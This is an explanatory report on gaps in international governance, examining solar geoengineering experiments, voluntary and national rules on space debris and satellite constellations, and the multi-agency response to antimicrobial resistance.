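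Public objections have sometimes stopped experiments that no treaty would have stopped. Harvard University planned an experiment, SCoPEx, that would have released a small quantity of particles from a balloon to study how they behave. The team intended to test the equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles, but called off the flight after protests from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The experiment would have had a good claim to the CBD's exemption for small studies, and the CBD decision did not bind the United States anyway.

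Some American states have gone further than any international body. Tennessee banned the release of chemicals intended to affect the weather or the intensity of sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. In Florida, a violation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Many supporters of these laws were thinking of the false "chemtrails" theory that aircraft are already secretly spraying the population, and the bans also cover ordinary cloud seeding for rain. Unlike the CBD decision, the state bans are binding and carry penalties. But they apply only within each state, so a company can move elsewhere, as Make Sunsets did when it left Mexico.

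In May 2025 the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for 21 projects on ways to cool the climate, including five with small outdoor experiments. The agency requires an environmental assessment and consultation with local people before any outdoor experiment can begin, and the government says it has no plans to deploy SRM. ETC Group believes that several members of the CBD are sponsoring experiments that may violate the moratorium. British officials can answer that the 2010 decision allows small, carefully assessed studies. The CBD has no procedure for deciding who is right, so the United Kingdom interprets the exemption for itself, much as the German research ministry did when it judged the LOHAFEX experiment, which it was also funding.

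## Space debris: voluntary guidelines and no regulator

In orbit, unlike in the stratosphere, treaties from the 1960s and 1970s make some government responsible for almost every object, including satellites launched by companies, and sometimes liable for damage it causes. But no international body decides how many satellites may fly or can make anyone remove a dead one.

### How debris multiplies

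Space debris is human-made material in orbit that no longer serves a purpose, from whole satellites and rocket stages to flecks of paint. In low Earth orbit, which extends to an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres, objects travel at 7 to 8 kilometres a second, and objects on crossing paths typically collide at around 10 kilometres a second. At that speed, a fragment one centimetre across can destroy a satellite. At an altitude of 400 kilometres, thin air pulls debris down within a few years. At 800 kilometres this can take a century or more, so debris accumulates there.

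In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais calculated that collisions in orbit could create a belt of debris. They thought it could begin to form before 2000 and become a serious problem in the following century. Any object in a region can hit any other, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the expected number of collisions. Each collision also adds fragments. Once a region is crowded enough, collisions create fragments faster than air drag removes them, and the debris keeps multiplying even if nobody launches anything more.

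This "Kessler syndrome" would take decades or centuries to unfold. The European Space Agency's yearly report on the space environment, ESA (2026), projects that collisions among existing objects will increase the debris in low orbit even without further launches. If present trends continue, a cascade could follow over the next few centuries. So far, most fragments have come from break-ups other than collisions, such as explosions of leftover fuel. Accidental break-ups have averaged almost ten a year for two decades.

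The previous edition, ESA (2025), counted about 40,000 tracked objects, of which some 11,000 were active satellites. It estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris are larger than one centimetre, most of them too small to track. A news digest, Tianjiangshuo's *Space Debris Surge Threatens Climate Satellites as Avoidance Maneuvers Accelerate* (2026), attributes to ESA a newer count of over 44,000 tracked objects, up from about 16,000 in 2005. Part of that rise comes from better sensors, which can now track smaller pieces.

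### What the treaties and agencies cover

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basis of space law. Under Article VI, states are responsible for all their national activities in space, and must authorise and continually supervise those of private companies. Article IX requires them to act with "due regard" to other states' interests, and to consult beforehand if they expect an activity to cause harmful interference. The treaty doesn't mention debris. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, blames much of the present difficulty on such broad terms, which the parties have never defined.

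Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite stays under the control of the state that registered it, and ownership doesn't lapse when it stops working. Maritime law lets a company salvage an abandoned ship and claim a reward, but space law has no equivalent. A company would need Russia's permission to remove an old Soviet rocket stage, and these stages are among the largest derelict objects in crowded orbits.

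The 1972 Liability Convention sets two standards. A launching state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it was not at fault. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and settled for 3 million. But for damage in orbit, the claimant has to prove fault. Sandler considers this essentially impossible without an agreed standard of care for operators, so the convention does little to discourage the creation of debris. It also covers only harm to people and property, so a state that makes an orbit more dangerous owes nothing until its debris hits something.

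The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) drafted both treaties. It has over a hundred members, decides by consensus, and covers subjects from debris to asteroid defence. It can recommend guidelines but cannot license satellites, inspect operators or impose penalties.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has somewhat more power over a narrower subject. It allocates radio frequencies and coordinates positions in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. It does this to prevent radio interference and does not assess whether satellites might collide. Governments can therefore file for huge constellations at little cost. Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021, and a Chinese institute filed for almost 200,000 at the end of 2025. Many of these satellites will never be launched. Sandler calls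 any extension of the ITU's mandate "a political non-starter".

The technical expertise belongs to the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), which ESA, NASA and the Japanese and Russian space agencies founded in 1993. It now has 13 members, including the Chinese and Indian agencies. The members compare research and recommend practices, but the committee has no authority even over its own members' launches.

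Each satellite thus has a state responsible for it, but nobody is responsible for the total number of satellites in an orbit. In Ruddigkeit and colleagues' terms, the rules on individual satellites have deficits, and the crowding that satellites cause together is a gap.

### Who could have sued over the collision of 2009

On 10 February 2009, a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a defunct Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia. They hit at 11.7 kilometres a second and broke into more than 2,000 trackable fragments. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites.

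Only states can claim under the Liability Convention, so the Iridium company would have had to persuade the US government to act for it. The United States would have had a year to present a claim to Russia through diplomatic channels. It could easily have shown that a Russian satellite had destroyed American property, but to prove fault it would also have had to identify something Russia should have done differently. Cosmos 2251 had failed in the 1990s and could not manoeuvre, and no binding rule required Russia to remove it or to warn others about it.

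Russia could have answered that only Iridium 33 could have moved, but American fault would also have been hard to prove. A public forecast had the satellites passing almost 600 metres apart, and several other approaches predicted for that day looked closer. Iridium received too many imprecise warnings to act sensibly on each one. Russia had also lost only a satellite that no longer worked.

The convention counts a state as a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites, because a Russian rocket had carried Iridium 33 into orbit from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. A third country whose satellite was later hit by a fragment could have claimed against the launching states of either satellite, but it would have had to trace the fragment to the collision and prove fault. If diplomacy failed,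 it could have requested a claims commission, whose award binds the parties only if they have agreed to be bound.

Neither government made a claim. Iridium moved a spare satellite into the gap within weeks. The collision had a more lasting effect on the US military, which had routinely checked only a small share of active satellites for close approaches. It began to check all of them and warn their operators, including foreign ones. This service has probably prevented more collisions than the Liability Convention, but no treaty obliges the United States to continue it.

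### Three sets of guidelines

The IADC published its guidelines in 2002. Under them, operators should avoid releasing debris in normal use, prevent explosions by emptying fuel tanks and discharging batteries, avoid collisions, and clear the most useful orbits when a mission ends. They should leave no satellite or rocket stage in low orbit for more than 25 years after its mission, a limit NASA had already used in the 1990s.

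COPUOS adopted a shorter version by consensus in 2007, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. The UN guidelines had the support of more governments but contained fewer measurable terms. They drop the 25-year figure and ask operators only to limit how long dead objects stay in low orbit. They also state that they are not legally binding.

The committee did not agree on the next set until 2019. These 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities ask governments to regulate their operators, share contact details and orbital data, and assess close approaches. Officials from several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the costs and benefits of complying and do not treat the guidelines as a legal duty. This means that agencies are least likely to follow a guideline when doing so is expensive.

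### How many operators comply

ESA infers compliance from observed orbits, and the result depends heavily on which satellites are counted. Many fly so low that air drag will remove them within 25 years whatever the operator does. Of the satellites under 1,000 kilograms that have finished their missions since 2020, 86 to 99 per cent, depending on size, were in such orbits. Among heavier satellites, which would produce more fragments in a collision, only 57 per cent will be gone within 25 years.

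By a stricter measure, which includes only the low-orbit satellites that needed to act to comply, between 5 and 85 per cent met the 25-year limit each year over the last decade, with a clear upward trend. Between 5 and 65 per cent met a five-year limit. Rocket stages did better, with 45 to 90 per cent meeting the 25-year limit. Launch companies now steer over 65 per cent of stages into a controlled re-entry, up from 10 per cent a decade ago. In geostationary orbit, where operators have long had a commercial interest in freeing valuable positions, between 70 and 90 per cent of satellites reached a disposal orbit.

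These are large improvements, but the guidelines may not explain all of them. ESA links some of the rise to big constellations, whose operators choose low orbits partly because signals then have less far to travel. Almost 90 per cent of constellation satellites comply naturally because their orbits are low. The operators also have to fly replacements through the same orbits, so their dead satellites threaten their own fleets first. Companies with one or two satellites at 800 kilometres have much less reason to use fuel on disposal.

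The usual target for successful disposal is 90 per cent. ESA thinks operators need to get close to 100 per cent soon, because even meeting the target would not reduce the amount of debris.

### Licences instead of an international regulator

Governments have made some of the guidelines binding through the licences that Article VI in effect requires. A 2008 French law requires operators to meet technical rules on debris. The most influential regulator is the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they use radio. In 2022 it cut the time allowed for disposing of satellites in low orbit from 25 years to five. The rule has applied to new satellites since September 2024, including foreign ones whose operators want to serve American customers. A company from a country with weak rules may therefore have to meet the American standard, much as a Dutch laboratory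 that takes American money has to follow American rules on viruses.

A regulator can also punish operators that break the terms of their licence. In 2023 the FCC fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a geostationary satellite well below its agreed disposal orbit. It was the commission's first fine over debris, and it was very small for a company with billions in revenue.

In an earlier case, the FCC refused to license four tiny satellites from Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because trackers might not be able to follow them. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018, and later paid a $900,000 settlement. The FCC could punish Swarm because the company was American and wanted further licences. A firm with no interest in the American market could seek a licence from a more lenient government, just as a company fertilising the ocean could look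 for a ship under another flag.

The FCC's authority over debris is uncertain. Its main job is to regulate communications, and in 2022 leaders of the House science committee objected that Congress had never clearly given it that authority. ESA also adopted a five-year limit in 2023. Its standard further requires that a dead object have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of colliding with anything larger than one centimetre before re-entry, but it binds only ESA's own projects.

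The proposed EU Space Act would set binding rules on debris, tracking, collision avoidance and re-entry for all member states. The European Commission sent the proposal to the other EU institutions on 26 June 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). Foreign operators could enter the EU market if the EU judged their home country's rules equivalent.

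Progress on the EU space act has been slow. According to the European Parliament's *EU space law*, ministers broadly supported the act's aims in December 2025 but asked for a simpler version. They also discussed military uses. In May 2026, the EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, argued that satellites with both civilian and military uses must meet the same technical requirements because they cause the same debris. Agence Europe's *member states note progress on space act* reports that he hoped for agreement in the second half of the year.

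That now looks unlikely. The European Parliament's industry committee approved its version of the EU Space Act in November by 72 votes to one and backed opening negotiations with governments, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). An earlier timetable, in ISS Tracker's *European Parliament member sees support for EU Space Act there*, put final adoption in 2027. The rules would apply two years after they enter into force and exempt anything launched before 2030, according to BILL, a legislative tracker. Operators therefore have several years to launch satellites that the act would never cover.

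### Anti-satellite tests

Licences do not stop governments from creating debris on purpose. On 11 January 2007 China destroyed its old weather satellite Fengyun-1C with a missile at an altitude of about 865 kilometres. The test produced more than 3,000 trackable fragments, the most from any single event. A month later, with China taking part, a COPUOS subcommittee agreed the draft guidelines, one of which is that states should avoid deliberate destruction that leaves long-lived debris. Fragments from the test and from the 2009 collision were still causing close approaches in 2025, according to ESA data.

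The United States in 2008 and India in 2019 destroyed satellites at much lower altitudes, so most of the debris fell out of orbit within months. In November 2021 Russia hit a dead satellite at about 480 kilometres and created over 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Tests of these missiles arguably breached the treaty's duties of due regard and consultation, but no state has brought a case. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop such tests, and that December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to ask all states to make the same promise. Of the four countries that had carried out such tests, only the United States voted for the resolution,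 while Russia and China voted against it and India abstained.

The resolution is not binding. It covers only destructive tests with missiles launched from the Earth's surface or from aircraft, and leaves out other weapons and any use in war. Russia and China objected that it did not limit the weapons themselves, and have long preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space. American governments have rejected their draft treaties, arguing that they would be impossible to verify and would not stop states from developing ground-based missiles. Still, a narrow ban on tests is easier to verify than most arms control, because anyone with a good radar can see the debris.

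### Close approaches and a million new satellites

Satellites now often have to dodge debris and one another. SpaceX's Starlink, by far the largest satellite network, made over 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, or almost one a week for each satellite (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). The figure is high partly because SpaceX moves a satellite when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds about three in ten million, whereas many operators wait until it reaches one in ten thousand. Manoeuvring this often also makes it harder for everyone else to predict where the satellites will be.

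Unlike most debris, an active satellite may change course without notice. In December 2025 a satellite from a Chinese launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX complained that nobody had coordinated with it. Four years earlier, China had complained to the UN that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that the risk had been too low to require a warning. COPUOS members could discuss the incident but had no agreed threshold for settling the dispute.

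SpaceX now regards operators' failure to share their planned orbits as the main collision hazard, according to the title of SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). Sayers points out in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (2026) that the company's proposed remedy depends on its rivals' cooperation. Chinese operators may well hesitate to rely on an American competitor that is also a military supplier. The 2019 sustainability guidelines already recommend sharing planned orbits, but they are not binding.

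On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's request to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. They would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The first must be in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040 (Neenan 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX may never build anything like the full number. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns, including about collisions and re-entries (*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

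The economists Bongers and Torres estimated in 2023 that about 72,000 satellites could orbit Earth before the Kessler syndrome might begin, a figure cited in *what floats around comes around* by SIDC, the Belgian space-weather centre. Any single number is crude, because the limit depends on the satellites' altitude and size and on how reliably operators remove them. Even if SpaceX disposed of 99 per cent of a million satellites, 10,000 would be left dead in orbit, almost as many as the 11,000 active satellites of 2025. Those near 500 kilometres would fall within several years, while those near 1,000 kilometres could remain for centuries.

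### Have voluntary rules been enough?

The voluntary guidelines have arguably worked tolerably well. Nearly seventy years after the first satellite, collisions between large objects are still very rare. Disposal has improved a great deal, a voluntary 25-year limit has become a binding five-year limit in the most important market, and the largest operator moves its satellites long before most others would. Governments achieved this without a new treaty, which might have taken decades and fixed the 25-year limit in law.

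ESA is less satisfied. It projects that, if current behaviour continues, the risk from all objects in low orbit over the next 200 years will be four times a threshold based on 2014 launch traffic and good compliance with the guidelines. The projection starts from current traffic, so it makes no allowance for a million extra satellites. One can still object that the choice of 2014 is somewhat arbitrary and that nobody can forecast space traffic for two centuries.

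The compliance figures are consistent with both views because they measure how well each operator behaves, while the danger depends on how many objects are in orbit. Licensing has the same limitation. The FCC can assess whether an applicant's satellites are safe enough, but it has no authority over Chinese constellations in neighbouring orbits, just as China has none over SpaceX's. The rarity of collisions is not very reassuring either, because debris builds up for decades before it causes many of them. On balance, national licensing seems a reasonable substitute for an international regulator in getting individual satellites disposed of, but a poor one in deciding how many an orbit can hold.

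Sandler thinks that no spacefaring nation would accept international supervision, and that the Outer Space Treaty, with more than 110 parties, is practically impossible to amend. Sandler instead proposes adding a Conference of the Parties, which the treaty lacks, so that members could agree on what the existing words mean, as the members of the London treaties did for ocean fertilisation in 2008. Sandler argues that this would turn consensus into binding law. That may be too optimistic, since the CBD's decision on geoengineering came from such a conference and is not directly binding. Russia, China or the United States could also block any interpretation if the conference worked by consensus. But if the parties agreed on what "due regard" requires of an operator whose satellite is failing, a future claimant would at least have a standard against which to prove fault.

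## Antimicrobial resistance: four agencies share the problem

Four international agencies work on antimicrobial resistance. The WHO deals with patients, the others deal with livestock, food and the environment, and the four have had a formal partnership since 2022. But each is responsible only for its own part, and all four can do their jobs reasonably well while resistance keeps getting worse.

### How resistance arises and spreads

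Antimicrobials include antibiotics, which act on bacteria, and drugs against viruses, fungi and parasites. An antibiotic kills the most vulnerable bacteria first. If a few happen to have a mutation that lets them survive, they multiply in the space the others leave. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another on small loops of DNA called plasmids, even between species, so a harmless gut bacterium can give a gene to one that causes pneumonia.

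Any use of an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, even when it saves a life. But much antibiotic use doesn't help patients, as when doctors prescribe the drugs for colds, which are viral. Farmers give antibiotics to sick animals, to healthy ones in crowded herds to prevent disease and, in some countries, to livestock to make them grow faster. People and animals excrete much of what they take, and drug factories discharge more. In 2007 Swedish researchers reported that water leaving a treatment plant near Hyderabad, which took waste from about 90 Indian drug manufacturers, contained a higher concentration of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin than the blood of patients taking the drug.

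The history of colistin, an antibiotic of last resort, shows how these routes connect. In November 2015 researchers in China reported a plasmid gene for colistin resistance in bacteria from pigs, raw meat and hospital patients. Scientists soon found the same gene in samples from many other countries. China stopped farmers from using colistin as a growth promoter in 2017, and within about two years the gene had become much less common in both pigs and people there. The Chinese government could do this because it had authority over farms as well as hospitals, and no international agency has authority over either.

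### Counting the deaths

Death certificates rarely mention resistance, so researchers have to estimate its toll. The most widely used estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, published in *The Lancet* in 2022 and 2024. The 2024 study draws on 520 million records. The researchers estimated how many people in each country died with an infection, which bacteria were responsible, how often those bacteria resisted each drug, and how much resistance raised a patient's risk of dying.

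The WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) reports that resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.7 million. The smaller figure is how many fewer people would have died if all the resistant infections had been treatable, and the larger is how many fewer would have died if those patients had had no infection at all. The smaller figure is the better measure of the harm resistance does, since many of the other patients would have died of a treatable infection too. Both figures are uncertain where laboratories are scarce, as they are in many of the countries with the heaviest burden.

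On current trends, the project expects resistance to cause about 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, with a range of 33 to 46 million. The WHO draft cites this as "up to" 39 million, although it is the central forecast, not a maximum. Yearly deaths would reach about 1.9 million in 2050, far below the 10 million a year that a British government review warned of in 2014, a figure that is still cited. The review used scenarios in which resistance rose steeply and counted HIV and malaria as well as bacterial infections.

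Between 1990 and 2021, deaths caused by antimicrobial resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 per cent among people over 70. Vaccines and cleaner water probably explain much of the fall, because they prevent infections that would otherwise need effective drugs.

### Which agency was responsible for what

The WHO is responsible for human health. It advises on treatment, collects national data, and sorts antibiotics into three groups: Access drugs for common infections, Watch drugs that doctors should use more sparingly, and Reserve drugs for when others fail. But it cannot stop a pharmacist from selling antibiotics without a prescription, and it has no authority over veterinary drugs.

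The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) helps governments and farmers reduce the need for antibiotics through hygiene, vaccination and better husbandry. It also has a mandate to raise food production, which gives it good access to agriculture ministries but some reason to be careful about restricting what farmers use.

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), founded in 1924, is outside the UN system. It sets standards for animal health, including the responsible use of veterinary antimicrobials, and collects data on how much of these drugs countries use. World Trade Organization rules recognise its standards, so governments that restrict imports of animals have a reason to follow them. WOAH cannot inspect farms or cap a country's antimicrobial use.

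UNEP, the UN's environment agency, covers pollution, but for years it did little work on resistance. No environmental treaty sets limits on antibiotics in rivers or factory waste.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and the WHO created in 1963, sets international food standards. To protect consumers, it limits how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat, milk or eggs. A farmer can comply by stopping the drug some days before slaughter, however much the herd has already received. A separate Codex code of practice on resistance, revised in 2021, advises against using medically important drugs to promote growth, but it is voluntary.

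Together these mandates left at least three gaps. Nobody regulated drug residues in the environment, and the WHO published its first guidance on waste from antibiotic factories only in September 2024. Nobody was responsible for the total quantity of antimicrobials used on the world's farms. And no agency could fix the market for new antibiotics. Doctors rightly keep an effective new antibiotic in reserve and prescribe it for short periods, so its maker sells very little. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. The WHO can list the bacteria that most urgently need new drugs, but it has no money to reward a company for developing one. Since 2022 England's health service has paid fixed yearly fees for two antibiotics regardless of how much it uses, but one country's fees are too small to support the whole market.

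Overlapping mandates also let governments choose the forum that suits them. In 2017 the WHO recommended that farmers stop giving medically important antibiotics to healthy animals to promote growth or prevent disease. The US Department of Agriculture rejected the guidelines as unsound science and complained that the WHO had acted before a Codex group could meet. Codex decides by consensus where it can, and its members include the big meat exporters. Its 2021 code still allows some preventive use.

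Responsibility can fail when several agencies share a problem, as well as when no rule covers it. Critics can point to a missing rule, but nearly every part of the resistance problem has a body that can report real progress, such as more laboratories, better guidelines or fewer growth promoters. Yet a resistance gene can move from a pig to a river to a hospital. No single agency has to explain why there are more such genes than a decade ago, and each can truthfully say that part of the cause lies with somebody else.

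The same division exists inside governments. Health ministers sit in the World Health Assembly, agriculture ministers mostly deal with the FAO, chief veterinary officers with WOAH and environment ministers with UNEP. A plan for all four sectors therefore needs support from officials who may disagree with others in their own government.

### From the first action plan to a target for 2030

Governments first tried to coordinate the response through the WHO. In May 2015 the World Health Assembly adopted a Global Action Plan, which the governing bodies of the other agencies later welcomed. The plan's five objectives were to raise awareness, improve data, prevent infections, use antimicrobials better and make investment in new ones worthwhile. It asked every country to have a national plan within two years. It was not binding and set no numerical targets for deaths or antimicrobial use.

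Much of the political progress came from ministerial conferences. *From dialogue to progress* (2026), by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, credits a 2014 meeting in the Netherlands with speeding up the action plan and leading to the first UN General Assembly meeting on the subject, in September 2016. The General Assembly meeting's declaration made resistance a concern for heads of government, but again set no targets. It also led to an Interagency Coordination Group to advise on how the system should work.

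The group reported in 2019 and proposed three new bodies: a group of leaders to keep up political pressure, a platform for governments, companies and campaigners, and an independent panel to assess the evidence. The Global Leaders Group began work in 2020, led by the prime ministers of Barbados and Bangladesh. Its members are current and former heads of state, ministers and senior officials, but they serve as individuals, so they can lobby governments but cannot commit any government to action.

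The WHO, the FAO and WOAH agreed in 2010 to cooperate on health risks that people and animals share, and signed a formal memorandum in 2018. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, joined in March 2022, seven years after the first action plan, and the group became the Quadripartite. UNEP's late entry helps to explain why pollution has received so little attention. The WHO hosts a joint secretariat that coordinates the four agencies' work on resistance. Their approach, called One Health, treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected.

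In November 2022 a conference in Muscat produced the first global targets with deadlines for the use of antimicrobials in people and animals. Only 47 countries supported them.

The whole UN General Assembly backed the declaration of September 2024. Governments promised to reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent by 2030, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million. They also agreed that Access antibiotics should make up at least 70 per cent of human use, and that at least 60 per cent of countries should have funded national plans by 2030. An early draft proposed cutting antimicrobial use on farms, which no agency owned, by at least 30 per cent. In the final text, governments promised only to try to "meaningfully reduce" the quantity, with no numerical target.

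The target on deaths is less demanding than it looks, because it requires a fall to about 4.46 million and the estimate for 2021 was already 4.7 million. Part of the fall to 4.7 million may come from changes in the model and from Covid-19 measures that reduced other infections. A government could therefore claim progress without doing much about resistance. But the same researchers expect associated deaths to reach 8.2 million by 2050, so even holding the figure steady would be an achievement.

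In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental side of resistance, which IISD lists among UNEP's new areas of work. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly approved the second Global Action Plan, which runs to 2036, according to Salud y Fármacos' *La Asamblea Mundial de la Salud aprueba el Plan de Acción Mundial* (2026). The draft before the Assembly had six objectives and put more weight than the 2015 plan on preventing infections, on pollution, and on funding and accountability. It repeated the 10 per cent target for deaths but, like the declaration, had no figure for farms. It asked countries to phase out antimicrobials for growth promotion, starting with the medically important ones, but set no date. The other three agencies' governing bodies were to consider the plan in 2026 and 2027, so more than a year may pass before all four have considered it.

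### The evidence panel that was due in 2025

The independent panel has taken longest. The WHO consulted governments on its terms of reference in 2020, but they could not agree and the effort lapsed. Five years after the original proposal, Ruckert, Hoffman and colleagues found in *Intergovernmental or fully independent?* (2025) that no authoritative body was bringing the evidence together and setting out policy options.

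The 2024 declaration invited the Quadripartite to establish the panel in 2025, after open consultation with all member states. Like many UN mandates, it also told the agencies to make use of existing resources. Under the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Roadmap for Establishing an Independent Panel for Evidence for Action* (2025), the launch would take place in December of that year. (AMR is the usual abbreviation for antimicrobial resistance.)

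The agencies held an online survey in July and August 2025 and circulated a first draft, the "zero draft", in September. In that draft, the governing body was a plenary of governments and experts, with a bureau, an expert committee and a secretariat beneath it. This structure resembled that of the IPCC, where governments approve the main conclusions line by line.

The November 2025 draft removed the plenary and the bureau. A committee of 30 independent experts would now make decisions by consensus and meet twice a year, according to a Canadian research group and a European society of infection specialists (Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID, 2025). UNEP would host a secretariat run by all four agencies. Governments could suggest topics but could attend meetings only as observers.

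Governments could comment from 11 to 25 November, and the launch was planned for 10 December. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had advised its members on the drafts. Its paper *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025) is the best public guide to poorer countries' concerns. The South Centre accepted that the new design was simpler and welcomed the larger committee. But it objected that the agencies had not explained why governments had lost their role in decisions, and that countries unable to pay for travel would have little influence as observers. It suggested making every meeting hybrid.

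The South Centre also worried that the panel would depend from the start on the Quadripartite agencies, which it ought to be able to criticise. Under the draft, each agency would have a seat on the expert committee, though it was unclear whether that included a vote. As the secretariat, the agencies would also help to write the work programme and choose the first experts. The South Centre wanted them to be observers instead.

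Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID saw a different risk, that governments may ignore independent scientists, even though those scientists can reach conclusions that governments would have watered down. The IPCC's approval process is slow and lets reluctant states weaken the text, but those states then find the text hard to disown. For antimicrobial resistance, independence seems worth more than government approval, because much of the useful work concerns practical questions such as which measures reduce infections most cheaply. This assumes the panel is independent of the four agencies as well as of governments.

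Instead of launching the panel, the agencies held an event in Nairobi on 10 December "to advance discussions" on establishing it, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*. In March 2026 they published a summary of the governments' comments. Two months later the draft action plan listed the panel among the global bodies that governments had already established, while ReAct called it an unfinished part of the system.

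ReAct was right. Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) announced in November 2026 that the Quadripartite would establish the panel "later this year". By then the agencies had prepared its terms of reference, a conflict-of-interest policy, and procedures for choosing members and topics. In September 2024, the same week they agreed on the AMR panel, governments had also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025.

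### Has coordination changed anything?

The clearest result of the first action plan is that over 170 countries have written national plans covering several sectors. Only 10 per cent reported dedicated domestic funding for their plans in 2024, and the 2024 declaration sets a target of 60 per cent by 2030. The figures on plans and funding come largely from a survey in which governments assess themselves, and a budget line does not guarantee enough money to carry out the plan.

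Eili Klein and colleagues found in 2024 that sales of antibiotics for human use in 67 countries grew by about 16 per cent between 2016 and 2023. Some of that growth is welcome, because many people in poor countries still die for lack of an ordinary antibiotic. But *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) describes an August 2026 study that found persistent overuse in 72 per cent of the countries and territories with data.

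The trend on farms is less clear. ReAct says antimicrobial use in animals is still increasing worldwide. The draft action plan reports a 5 per cent fall between 2020 and 2022, based on data covering 71 per cent of the world's livestock by weight. Both could be true, because WOAH measures use relative to the animals' weight, and total use can rise as herds grow even if that measure falls. According to the plan, use in farming could increase by almost 30 per cent between 2019 and 2040, to more than 142,000 tonnes.

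The largest reductions in antibiotic use have come where governments passed laws or set firm national targets. The EU banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, and sales of antibiotics for farm animals in 25 European countries fell by about half between 2011 and 2022. A 2023 EU regulation extends the growth-promoter ban to imported meat and other animal products, which puts pressure on exporters much as American licences do on foreign satellite operators. Some of these measures began before the first Global Action Plan, so not much of the credit for them belongs to the plan.

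Resistance is still spreading. The WHO reported in 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant, and that resistance had increased between 2018 and 2023 in over 40 per cent of the combinations of bacteria and drugs it tracked. There is little sign so far that coordination has slowed the overall trend, though resistance might have been worse without it.

Funding is the weakest part of the response. The agencies have had a joint trust fund since 2019, and the 2024 declaration set a target of $100 million to help countries pay for their plans. In May 2026 ReAct was still urging governments to work towards that sum. It is tiny compared with the nearly $1 trillion in economic gains that the draft plan expects from prevention and new drugs by 2050. Established donors have also pulled back. In 2025 the United Kingdom decided to end the Fleming Fund, which had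 paid for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries, and the United States has left the WHO. Fletcher reports that the UN bodies in charge of the response face budget cuts and questions about their leadership.

### A treaty, a lead agency or four partners

The Interagency Coordination Group raised the idea of a binding agreement in 2019, and some governments formally called for a treaty that year. ReAct now wants states to decide whether soft law is enough to meet the 2024 targets. The economic argument for a treaty is strong. Whoever uses an antibiotic benefits, but everyone bears the loss of effectiveness. A country that restricts its farmers' antibiotic use may lose sales to one that does not. With a treaty, governments could accept limits together, and rich countries could pay for access to medicines and better sanitation in return for restraint.

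The 2024 declaration suggests that governments are not ready for a binding agreement. They would not accept even a voluntary 30 per cent cut in antimicrobial use on farms, so a binding agreement would probably contain general duties and leave the quantities to each country. Antibiotics are also harder to regulate than ozone-depleting chemicals, which industry could replace. Some countries need to use more antibiotics, and the same drug may be wasted on one patient and essential for another. The WHO's power to adopt binding regulations might address part of the problem more quickly, but it covers the international spread of disease and would be an awkward basis for regulating how farmers raise animals.

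If one agency were responsible, governments would at least know whom to blame. The WHO is the obvious candidate because it started the action plan and hosts the joint secretariat. However, it would need authority over the other agencies' work. The American reaction to its 2017 guidelines shows how agricultural interests might respond to that.

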